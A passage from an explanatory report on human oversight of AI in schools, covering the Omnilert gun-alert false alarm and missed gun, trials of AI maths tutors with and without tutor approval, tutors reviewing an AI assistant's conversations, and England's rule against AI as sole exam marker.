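The investigators also criticised the procedure. Fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The investigators asked the district to reconsider that number and to have staff open alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone would see the same display. They also recommended training senior school staff and police twice a year. They warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

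The district agreed to adopt the recommendations. The steps it listed at the time were all retraining and reminders, which may help people remember the rule but don't change which phones receive the picture. On 7 November 2025, two days after a staff safety meeting, another Omnilert alarm led officers to search Parkville High School, in the same district, while students waited in a supervised area. The officers found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI.

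### How often the alerts are wrong

The inspector general also looked at how many alerts each stage removed. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software had flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. The Banner puts the number of alerts sent to staff in the thousands. If that means 2,000, the lowest number that fits, the percentages work out like this:

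| Stage | Number over two years |
|---|---|
| Objects the software flagged | 50,000 |
| Discarded by Omnilert's monitoring (96%) | 48,000 |
| Forwarded to the district (4%) | 2,000 |
| Required police (fewer than 1% of those forwarded) | Fewer than 20 |

On these numbers, fewer than one flag in 2,500 needed the police. The company's filter leaves the district's safety staff with about three alerts a day instead of nearly 70, few enough to examine carefully.

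The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County were false positives. The report's figures do not quite support this, because some alerts that did not need the police showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A school would want to know about a student waving a realistic toy pistol, even if calling his parents is enough.

The figure covers only what the software flagged, so it doesn't mean that the software is wrong 99% of the time. Suppose the cameras picked up 100 million harmless objects in those two years and the software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000. It would have been right about 99.95% of them and still produced 50,000 false flags. Real guns in schools are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. The calculation also leaves out any gun the software failed to flag.

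Still, the share of alerts that need the police is the right figure for a principal deciding whether to call them, and it was below 1%. The 90% on the Kenwood alert suggested a much higher chance. If nine in ten alerts with that score really showed a gun, and every real gun required the police, then at most about one in 90 of the alerts that reached the district could have had that score. Otherwise, the percentage was badly inflated. Either way, seeing how often earlier alerts had needed the police would have helped the principal more.

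Some schools abandon detectors because of false alarms. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, which looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. It repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was "not near" that. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school turned it off and will get a refund. The maker, CurvePoint, described Hempfield as a test site and not a working deployment. The school had kept its walk-through detector, so it did not lose its existing protection when it dropped Wi-AI.

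### How the police came without the reviewers

Omnilert's staff passed on a harmless picture in the Kenwood alert, but the district's staff caught the mistake within two minutes, as the second check was meant to do. If only the central office could have called the police, no officers would have been sent to Allen.

A principal's phone call alone could also bring police. By Baum and Laux's test, the safety staff were in the loop for calls made by their own office, but not for the decision to send officers to Kenwood. They could neither approve nor prevent that decision, and at 7:17 they may not have known that anyone was making it.

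Their cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert's system and sent out a message, but it left the original picture in place. Everyone who had received the first message had to notice the second and understand that it overruled the first. The principal could bring in the police but knew too little to judge well whether she should, and the people who knew better had no control over whether she called.

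Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year and sends the alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. After reviewing an alert, his team can send the principal a picture and ask who the student is. Stoddard said the district had not had any false positives, but he also described students flagged for playing with toy weapons, so he probably meant that no false alarm had escalated. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger, but size seems a poor reason to send unreviewed pictures to more people.

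Telling principals early can help because they are in the building, may recognise the student, and can start a lockdown if the gun is real. Most of this benefit would remain if safety staff told the principal as soon as they had validated an alert, a minute or two later. The district could also keep its awareness messages but replace the linked picture with a large "cancelled" notice after a cancellation. That would have protected against the mistake at Kenwood if the principal opened the link after 7:06, but not if she had already saved the image.

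The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. A police department official had helped to cancel the alert, and at least nine of his colleagues had received it, but the officers in the cars did not know it had been cancelled. The system had a check at the start but no way to stop the police response afterwards. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. The last change would cost almost nothing, and it might have led the officers to approach four boys at a picnic table differently.

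### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert told CBS that "the system operated as designed", in a statement that PC Gamer quotes. The system had detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review, and the company's involvement ended when the reviewers marked the event as resolved. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done what it was supposed to do. The police department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

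Each of these statements is reasonable if it refers only to the speaker's own part of the process. But the district had also designed the awareness messages, and they worked as designed when they showed the principal an unreviewed picture. It was also unclear what she should have done with it. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Three days after the incident, the spokesperson corrected this and said that administrators should take such concerns directly to central office security staff. The principal's mistake is not surprising, since the district's own press office got the protocol wrong even with time to ask, and the principal was acting on a Monday evening when she thought a student had a gun.

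On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They accuse the police of searching and detaining them unlawfully, and Omnilert of negligence. In the complaint, they also allege that the district used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

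That goes too far, because the district did have a protocol for false alerts, and its safety staff followed it. The students' lawyers make a more precise claim in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). They fault the school and police officials for lacking sufficient protocols to stop a cancelled alert from bringing armed officers, and say school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. If they can prove this, the district will find it hard to argue that what happened was unforeseeable.

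The claim against the company is harder to assess. Omnilert defends its staff's decision to forward the picture by saying that it looks like a gun to most people, even those who know it isn't one. Allen, who was shown the picture by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release it, citing privacy, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A monitor who is unsure also has good reason to pass a picture on, since the district's staff will look at it again. But a principal who receives it may take the monitor's "verified" to mean that somebody has confirmed a gun. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, treats the case as a test of whether such companies are liable for false alarms. The case could matter well beyond Maryland, because Omnilert says its technology is in more than 600 schools.

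Besides damages, the students want a court order barring the district from using Gun Detect, or anything like it, until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They are asking that every alert pass a review before police respond.

### The gun that raised no alert

Omnilert faces a second lawsuit, over a missed gun rather than a false alarm. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras but did not detect his handgun. In May 2026 a student he had wounded sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the firm that resold the system.

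Nashville's school board had approved a contract worth more than $1 million for the technology in 2023, according to Luis A. (2026), in *Un superviviente de un tiroteo escolar demanda a la empresa*. After the shooting, the district's spokesman said the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to get an accurate reading. The wounded student alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that distance, angle, lighting and camera position could cause the software to miss a gun, and that the company promised too much in its advertising. No court has ruled on these allegations.

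Baltimore County's chain of review would not have helped at Antioch, because the monitoring staff and safety officials see only the images that the software flags. They never see a gun that it fails to detect, and training them better or adding a third reviewer would not change that. Confidence routing has the same weakness.

Lowering the threshold for an alert would catch some of the missed guns, but it would also produce many more false alarms for people to sort through. It would do little to detect a gun that covers only a few pixels in the corner of an image. Schools can test for that weakness by carrying replica guns past their cameras at different distances and in different light when the building is empty, then moving or adding cameras where the software fails. Some places will still be out of view of any camera, and a gun there will raise an alarm only if someone sees it and calls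 the police. A district that wants to prevent another incident like the one at Kenwood therefore cannot simply forbid its principals to make that call.

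## AI tutors: approving every message or reading the conversations afterwards

At Kenwood, safety staff cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, but other people already had the picture and could call the police. In 2025, five UK schools tried an AI maths tutor that drafted replies to students who had answered a question wrongly. Unlike the Kenwood alert, these replies went to nobody else before review. Human tutors were in the loop for every message, and approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw a reply. At Saarland University in Germany, an AI assistant for a statistics course answered students directly. Tutors there were on the loop, through asynchronous review, and read some of the conversations later.

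### A tutor behind every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial that covered seven weeks of lessons in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Eedi is an online platform for maths practice that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. Its questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, so a wrong answer usually shows what the student has misunderstood. For the trial, Google supplied LearnLM, a language model that it had trained further for teaching.

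Students who got the first question of a short unit wrong received help immediately. For 91 students, this was always a pre-written hint. The other 74 got a live text chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor worked alone or LearnLM drafted each message for the tutor to check. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both kinds of chat on the same day and were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. Because the same students and tutors took part in both kinds, a small trial could compare them fairly.

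LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. Its instructions were to ask guiding questions, keep messages short, never give away the answer and not reveal that it was a bot. The researchers had told students beforehand that tutors might use AI, but both kinds of chat looked the same on screen. This kept the comparison fair, but it also removed a possible check, because students who don't know that a machine wrote a message have less reason to question it.

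### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, about eight per chat. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited and changed the other 926. The trial's headline figure of 76.4% also counts drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Half of all the changes affected 59 characters or fewer.

Two tutors and the research team later sorted the changes by their main purpose, starting from categories that another AI model had suggested.

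| Main purpose of the change | Share of changed drafts | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 410 | The student has the right answer and LearnLM asks why it is right; the tutor explains instead |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | 311 | A question about subtracting 0 from 20 becomes a question about how many students are in the class |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 181 | "Okay" becomes "Great" |

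Most of the pacing changes let students end the chat. All five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One described the typical student's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" This happened partly because LearnLM's instructions allowed it to respond to a right answer by either ending the chat or "dig[ging] deeper" in case the student was guessing, and it often dug deeper.

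Like the Wisconsin counsellor who knew about a death in the family, tutors could also add information the system lacked. One liked to greet a student she had already helped twice, but LearnLM had no information about earlier chats.

### Errors in the messages nobody changed

Google and Eedi report that LearnLM's 3,617 drafts contained nothing harmful and only five factual errors (0.1%). In one, LearnLM told a student who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". In another, it put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence.

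The 0.1% figure may be too low, because the search for errors covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The researchers counted the 2,691 unedited messages but do not describe checking them for mistakes. The five errors found amount to 0.5% of the 926 edited drafts. Dividing them by all 3,617 drafts gives 0.1%, which is the correct error rate only if tutors never approved a message with an error in it.

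The five errors are only the ones that tutors caught, so five is a minimum. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter by one of the company's founders, nevertheless gives five as the total number of messages with any incorrect maths. If tutors caught half of the errors, there were ten, or 0.3% of all drafts, and if they caught one in five, there were 25, or 0.7%. Even that would be a low rate for a 2025 model. But students read the errors that tutors missed, and nobody can say how well the approval step worked without counting them. The finding that there was no harmful content has the same limitation, because it comes from the same search.

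Tutors may well have missed some errors, because they had little time for each message. After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors worked while six colleagues played students and kept opening new chats until the tutors could not keep up. With LearnLM drafting, a tutor could handle an average of 3.5 chats at once and finish about 41 an hour. That leaves 87 seconds for each chat, or about 11 seconds for each of eight drafts, including reading the student's message and typing any changes. Tutors in the real trial were probably under less pressure. Still, the Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment undercorrected marks that were plainly wrong, even though they had a checklist.

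A teacher who had not worked on the trial could check for errors by reading 300 of the unedited messages, chosen at random. At 20 seconds each, this would take only about 100 minutes. If she found no errors, the true error rate among all the unedited messages would very probably be below 1%.

### What the students learned

The trial measured learning in three ways: whether students correctly answered the same question on a second try, any later question in the unit, and the first question of the next unit. The last is the best test because the next unit covered a new topic and the student had no help with it. The square brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true figure, given the data and the statistical model.

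| Correct answers | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than a written hint at correcting the original mistake. On the new topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a chat drafted by LearnLM than after one with a tutor alone. The interval for this difference is −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM's help could have made students do slightly worse, though the researchers put the probability that it helped at 93.6%. The outcome was based on only one multiple-choice question answered later the same day, so the trial does not show whether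 students still knew more maths a month later.

According to Eedi's newsletter, Bibi Groot, who led the study for Eedi, thinks LearnLM had the advantage because it asked students to find their own mistakes, while the experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. If she is right, some of the tutors' changes may have made LearnLM's help less effective. In the pacing example in the table above, the tutor stopped asking the student to explain and supplied the explanation. But a frustrated student who stops reading learns nothing from further questions, so the tutor may have been right to stop asking them.

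### What the trial cannot say about approval

The trial cannot settle this. It compared tutors working alone with tutors who had LearnLM's drafts, so it measured the effect of giving tutors the AI. Measuring the effect of having tutors check the drafts would have required a third group of chats, in which the drafts went straight to the student.

Stanford's SCALE Initiative, which reviews research on AI in schools, overlooks this in *Research Notes* when it says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". Its evidence includes the share of messages that tutors approved with little or no editing. But if tutors changed a quarter of the drafts and a chat had about eight, the average student saw about two altered messages per chat. Perhaps these changes hardly mattered and LearnLM would have done as well alone, or perhaps they kept the student in the conversation.

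In the first trial, there was a good case for having tutors check everything. The students were children, and language models were known to make things up. A second trial with a similar design could have tested the checking itself, at least for some chats, but it did not. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), registered in April, planned to assign 1,200 students in ten UK schools to four groups for a term:

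- 225 students would get Eedi's standard written and video material.
- 375 would chat with an AI tutor that knew only about the current question and misconception.
- 375 would chat with an AI tutor that also knew about their past results and misconceptions.
- 225 would chat with a human tutor working alone.

The trial is a better test of learning than the first, because each student stays in one group throughout and the main outcome is a standardised maths test. But Eedi's *Launched*, which announced the start of the trial with 1,525 students, says that a human tutor reviews every message in both AI groups. The trial can show whether an AI tutor is more effective with access to a student's history, but, like the first, it cannot show what human approval adds. Eedi promised results for the summer of 2026, then for September, but had apparently not published any by early December.

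### AI tutors that work without approval

Eedi wants to move from checking every message, with a human in the loop, to having a human on the loop, according to its newsletter. The AI would run by itself, and a moderator would be alerted when a conversation went off track. Eedi's first American trial, in 2026–27, keeps human-in-the-loop supervision, according to its *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate*. A British trial in the same school year seems to be closer to the new model. Goel (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, describes an AI tutor in 28 schools that opens a conversation after a wrong answer, with a live human who joins if the student asks for help. The description does not mention anyone approving messages. About 15,000 students are due to take part, and the trial runs until June 2027. It compares the whole platform with ordinary teaching, so it will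 not isolate the effect of supervision.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the largest finished trial of an AI tutor whose messages reach students without prior approval. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Students who were behind in maths already attended small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions but not answers. A teacher ran each session and could follow students' progress on a dashboard.

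Test scores rose by a small amount, 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Students who practise on Khan Academy without an AI tutor improve by about as much, so the practice may account for the whole gain. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

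This is mildly reassuring about unsupervised tutoring, since the programme raised average scores. But students who rarely talk to an AI tutor have few chances to be misled by it, and a few bad explanations would not show up in a district's test results. The trial is also weak evidence on whether Eedi's students would have done as well without message approval. Eedi's chats opened automatically after a mistake, whereas for most of the Tennessee trial students had to click an icon to talk to Khanmigo, which could explain why Eedi's tutor got much more use.

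*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that separates the two features. The experiment gave 400 American adults three algebra problems about fences. After each answer, one group chatted with an AI tutor whose messages nobody checked. When they had made a mistake, the tutor led them to the right answer 64% of the time. On later questions of the same type, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read an explanation. They took nearly twice as long but found the session less frustrating, which suggests that an AI tutor can ask a lot of questions without annoying people. However, the model was newer than LearnLM, and the participants were paid adults who had chosen to be there and may have been more patient than a 14-year-old who wants to finish a maths lesson.

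Other evidence is mixed. In Deer Valley, Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students had access to an AI tutor called Goblins in 2025–26. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay (2026) cautions in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the students who used it more may simply have been more motivated. Teachers chose which problems to assign but did not control the conversations. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) reports that AI teaching was quick and mostly accurate but that one-to-one teaching by a person worked better.

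AI tutoring can also do harm without anyone seeing a bad message. At the University of Maryland, 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Barshay reports that it reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. Asher and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less because they asked it for answers. A human tutor approving each message might have passed every answer, since each could be correct and helpful. Limiting the chatbot in advance to giving hints removed the harm, although those students did no better than others who practised with a textbook and notes.

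People can also help without checking the AI. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports on two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who worked alone never used the platform, even though they had time set aside for it. Adults who sat with children to keep them working raised use by one to four minutes a week, but use remained low and the children's achievement did not improve.

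### Reading the conversations afterwards

At Saarland University, 159 students used an AI assistant, ALA, every week to work through statistics exercises. ALA replied without waiting for human approval. Eight tutors, themselves advanced students, taught weekly classes and marked exercises. Each also had to read at least five conversations a week, with students' names removed. The tutors noted anything ALA should have done differently and wrote feedback on how it should behave.

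For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed the tutors for three months, sitting in on 12 weekly meetings, holding two workshops and giving out four questionnaires. ALA had 2,493 interactions with students over the term. If each was a separate conversation and no two tutors read the same one, the minimum of five a week per tutor would have covered 480 conversations over 12 weeks, or about a fifth.

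Faas and colleagues argue that oversight fails if it is a bad job. Drawing on research on job design, they say oversight work should be stimulating and tolerable, and should give people a sense of mastery, some freedom in how they do it, and a connection with others. These five features add detail to two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, which are that overseers can keep their attention on the task and have reason to do it well. The Saarland tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, and complained mainly about stimulation, mastery and connection.

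The conversations were long and similar, and tutors kept giving the same feedback. They called the work "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore". One tutor said the hours were acceptable but the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Tutors found the work more rewarding when they caught a real fault or learned a way of explaining something that they could use in their own classes.

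Faas and colleagues point out that a tutor who learns about good teaching from an AI system becomes a less independent judge of it. Several of Eedi's tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning students from LearnLM. That may have made them better teachers, but it could also make them slower to notice when LearnLM's style of questioning did not suit a student.

Above all, the tutors could not see that their feedback made any difference, and for about the first two months it did not change ALA at all. They brought up the task less and less at their meetings as the term went on.

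### Six changes to the tutors' software

In week 9, the researchers gave the tutors a new version of the review software and changed ALA itself.

| Change | What it allowed | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and similar features | Among the most valued; made reading less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Showing a conversation to the other tutors, with a comment | Among the most valued; gave "a sense of community" |
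| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Discussed little, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Writing to the student concerned | Made the effect of stepping in clearer to some; students could not reply |
| Revised instructions for ALA | Seeing ALA change in response to feedback | Welcome, but it happened only once |

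Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. In the second workshop they praised the new contact with colleagues, but in the questionnaires seven of them rated their connection with others no higher than before. Perhaps a little contact made them notice how much was missing. The ratings come from eight people after about three weeks of use, so they can only suggest which changes are worth trying elsewhere.

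The filter was popular, but it could make the review less effective. A tutor who picks the most interesting conversations will miss mistakes in the dull ones, and can't judge from the chosen conversations how often ALA goes wrong. A course could deal with this by having each tutor read, say, three conversations chosen at random and two of their own choice.

### Why the feedback reached the system only once

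The lecturer held back the feedback because they wanted to know how good it was and how it might alter ALA before exposing students to any changes. The researchers used it once, in week 9, when they turned the most common comments into new instructions for ALA. The instructions were mainly to keep explanations of context short and to give hints that revealed less of the answer.

This caution was reasonable, because the tutors did not agree on what ALA should do. For example, nobody had told them how much a hint should reveal. One tutor noticed that something that seemed like a problem in one conversation seemed like the opposite in the next. Combining contradictory comments into a single set of instructions requires deciding whose view to follow. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can display a standard or help people discuss one, but that somebody responsible for the course has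 to choose it.

Eedi's tutors did not need an agreed standard, because each decided only whether they would be happy to send a particular message to a particular student. If two tutors disagreed, this affected only their own chats. But a comment that changes the assistant affects every student who uses it afterwards, so it needs more agreement.

But the delay left the Saarland tutors unable to change the outcome for two months, so they did not meet one of the conditions for effective oversight. Their feedback form came close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The course could have agreed on a short list of rules before the term began, then tested each proposed change on old conversations before students encountered it. That would have kept most of the lecturer's protection and let the tutors see results within a week or two.

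The study examined the tutors' experience of the work. It did not measure how many of ALA's mistakes they found or whether students learned more after the change.

### What each arrangement costs

In the Eedi simulation, a tutor alone finished about 35 chats an hour, compared with 41 when LearnLM wrote the drafts. Google and Eedi estimate that this cut the cost of a chat from £1.00 to £0.86, based on the average UK rate for online tutors of £35.29 an hour. Less than half a penny of the £0.86 pays for the AI, and the rest pays for the tutor. Having a tutor approve every message therefore gives up most of the possible saving, and a school that could not afford human tutors for all its students probably could not afford supervised AI tutors for them either. Khanmigo, with no tutor reading its messages, cost about $15 per student for a year.

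Paying tutors to wait for students may cost more than paying them to read messages. A supervised Eedi chat lasted about five minutes. If the statistics conversations at Saarland took no longer, approving the messages in all 2,493, one conversation at a time, would have taken around 210 hours, or just over two hours a week for each tutor. But students can open an assistant at any hour. To keep one tutor on duty from eight in the morning until midnight for 12 weeks, the university would have had to pay for 1,344 hours, with fewer than two conversations an hour on average. Eedi avoided this because its students worked in timetabled lessons, when many of them needed help at once.

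Reading the conversations afterwards takes much less work than approving every message, and the human tutors can do it whenever they like. At Saarland, the main drawback was the loss of the tutors' goodwill. A course also needs someone with the time to turn their comments into changes, which the original plan did not provide for.

### Which errors each can stop

Approving each message lets a tutor stop a bad one before the student sees it, if the tutor notices the fault. In the Eedi trial, a tutor stopped a message that misquoted the student's answer. But correcting one draft does not improve the next. The tutors stepped in about 410 times over pacing, and many of these changes were needed for the same reason, that LearnLM kept questioning students who already had the answer. Rewriting the "dig deeper" instruction after the first week might have prevented many of them.

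Reading conversations afterwards is better suited to recurring faults, because a tutor comparing several conversations can see what keeps going wrong, and one change to the assistant's instructions can correct it for everyone. By then a student may already have read a wrong explanation, but in tutoring that is often repairable, and a message the next day may be enough if the software allows one. If a student tells the assistant on Tuesday that someone is hurting her, however, a tutor who reads the conversation on Friday has seen it too late.

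The moderator in Eedi's plan could respond to that kind of message within minutes, if the system recognises it and raises an alert. Alerts would be much less useful against ordinary errors. The five mistakes that tutors caught might not have sent a conversation off track, since a student may accept that there are three numbers when there are two. Like the guns that Omnilert's software failed to flag, errors that students accept in this way would never reach the moderator. A school that switches to alerts would still need someone to read a random sample of the conversations that did not trigger one.

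Schools can also require approval for a limited time. A human tutor might approve every message for the first few weeks, while someone else uses the tutor's edits to improve the AI's instructions and checks a sample of the messages that went out unedited. If very few messages in the sample contain errors, the school has grounds to let messages go out without approval. It would need to repeat this process whenever the provider replaces the model, because the measured error rate applies only to the old model.

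## Marking students' work: a person for every mark in the UK, a sample in Texas

A tutor can correct a misleading hint the next day, but a student can lose a university place because of a wrong exam grade. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, does not let AI be the only marker of work that counts towards a qualification. Texas lets a computer mark most written answers in its state tests, while people mark about a quarter.

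### England's exam grades in 2020

England had a bad experience with automated grades in the summer of 2020, although the system was a statistical model rather than AI. The government had cancelled exams because of Covid-19, so schools estimated a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. For most A-levels, the exams that English students take at 18, Ofqual's model then calculated the spread of grades each school should get from the school's results over the previous three years and its current students' earlier exam results. It assigned those grades in rank order. If a school's record pointed to one fail in a class of 25, the lowest-ranked student failed, even if the teacher had estimated a C.

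The model lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level estimates, most of them by one grade. Nobody reviewed the grades student by student before they went out. Teachers were technically in the loop, because the model needed their rankings to produce grades, but they had no control over how it used the rankings.

Appeals offered little help. A school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data, or if the school's past results were a poor guide to its current students. Students could not appeal for themselves or challenge their place in the ranking. Two days before the results came out, the government promised that a good mock exam result would also be grounds for appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on the Saturday and withdrew them the same evening.

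Students protested, and the model's grades were especially hard to defend for strong students at schools with weak past results. Ofqual and the government abandoned the model's grades on 17 August, four days after publishing them. Students received their teacher's estimate, or the model's grade if that was higher.

### England's rule against AI as the only marker

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all exam boards and other awarding bodies to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained in a policy paper the following April that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It also feared that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency in AI marking could make results unfair.

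Ofqual requires human judgement by defining an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, quotes this definition and adds that the ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves for Gateway's qualifications. The ban does not cover ordinary homework, because Ofqual regulates only qualifications and national tests.

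Ofqual has kept to this position as AI has improved. In January 2026 it published a working paper on the subject and a blog post. The post, *Using AI in marking* (2026), describes AI as promising for checking human markers' work and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". On 16 July Ofqual reissued its 2024 policy paper with more about how it would support innovation. Its announcement, which an association of teachers of deaf children reposted as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

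In its January post, Ofqual makes a stronger case when it raises concerns about explanations than when it argues that language models lack "true semantic understanding". A language model can produce a fluent justification for a mark of 14 that has little to do with how it arrived at the number, so reading it doesn't help a student judge whether the mark is fair. Whether the model understands the student's work matters less, because an exam board can compare its marks with those of senior examiners without settling that question.

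Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that the present appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). In England, a reviewer can change the original mark only if it contains an error, and a mark that a competent examiner could reasonably have given does not count as an error. That deference makes sense when the first marker was a trained examiner. Exam boards would have to decide whether to defer to an AI's mark in the same way or give the student a completely new one.

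The digital assessment industry thinks Ofqual should move faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association points out that human markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use double marking and other checks. It wants regulators to ask whether AI can make this imperfect process more accurate and fair. It is reasonable to compare AI with human markers, but the answer will differ from exam to exam. As Ofqual notes, marking maths and marking English require very different things, so good results in one are no evidence about the other.

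The ban also doesn't specify how much a human marker has to do. An examiner who marks every script before comparing her marks with the AI's clearly complies. One who glances at the AI's mark and clicks "accept" has arguably not used the human judgement the rules require, but the exam board's records would look the same either way.

### Marking with AI in colleges and universities

Staff in UK colleges and universities ran into this problem when they tried AI marking. In 2025 Jisc, a non-profit that supplies these institutions with digital services, started a year-long pilot to see whether AI could reduce the time staff spend on marking and feedback. Some used products made for education (Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic), while others set up their own assistants in general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc imposed few rules, but it required a person to oversee any marking or feedback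 by AI.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, from May 2026, reports that human review was harder than it sounds. AI feedback looks like a complete evaluation of the student's work, and it can sway educators who are supposed to review it critically. Jisc also warns that review can become a formality, in which the educator skims the work and the feedback and then clicks "next". It does not say how often either happened.

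Jisc's explanation for the hasty checking is that staff took up AI to save time, so they expected to be able to trust its output to some extent. If they have to study both the essay and the AI's feedback carefully, they might as well mark the essay without AI.

The pilot's best solution was what Jisc calls dual marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes on it before seeing the AI's draft feedback. She then gives the tool her comments on both the work and the draft, and it uses them to write a second version. She concentrates on how well the piece works as a whole and on anything that stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes up the details.

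The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment stayed too close to the mark they saw. An educator who writes down her own view before seeing the AI's is less likely to do the same. She may still change her mind to agree with the AI, but her notes will show that she did.

Jisc says that dual marking saves time but gives no figure. Any saving has to come mostly from spending less time writing comments, since the educator still reads everything. Suppose a lecturer normally spends six minutes reading an essay and nine minutes writing comments. With dual marking, she might spend six minutes reading, two making notes and two checking the AI's draft, which cuts the total from 15 minutes to 10. If the student gets only a mark and no comments, dual marking saves almost no time.

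Graide looks for similarities between a student's work and earlier pieces that the educator has commented on, then suggests the comments she made before. It does not use a large language model. She must confirm that each comment fits, and Jisc compares her to a master checking an apprentice's work. Checking is easier because she already knows the standard and agrees with it. However, if she misjudged an early answer, the tool will suggest the same misjudgement for similar answers, and she may well accept it because the words are her own.

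Jisc gathered its findings from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. These findings help identify what can go wrong, but they don't show whether dual marking catches more incorrect marks than a quick glance would.

### Twelve graders with twenty minutes

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) looked at how people review AI marks. They ran four workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Some of the researchers later followed the statistics tutors at Saarland University.

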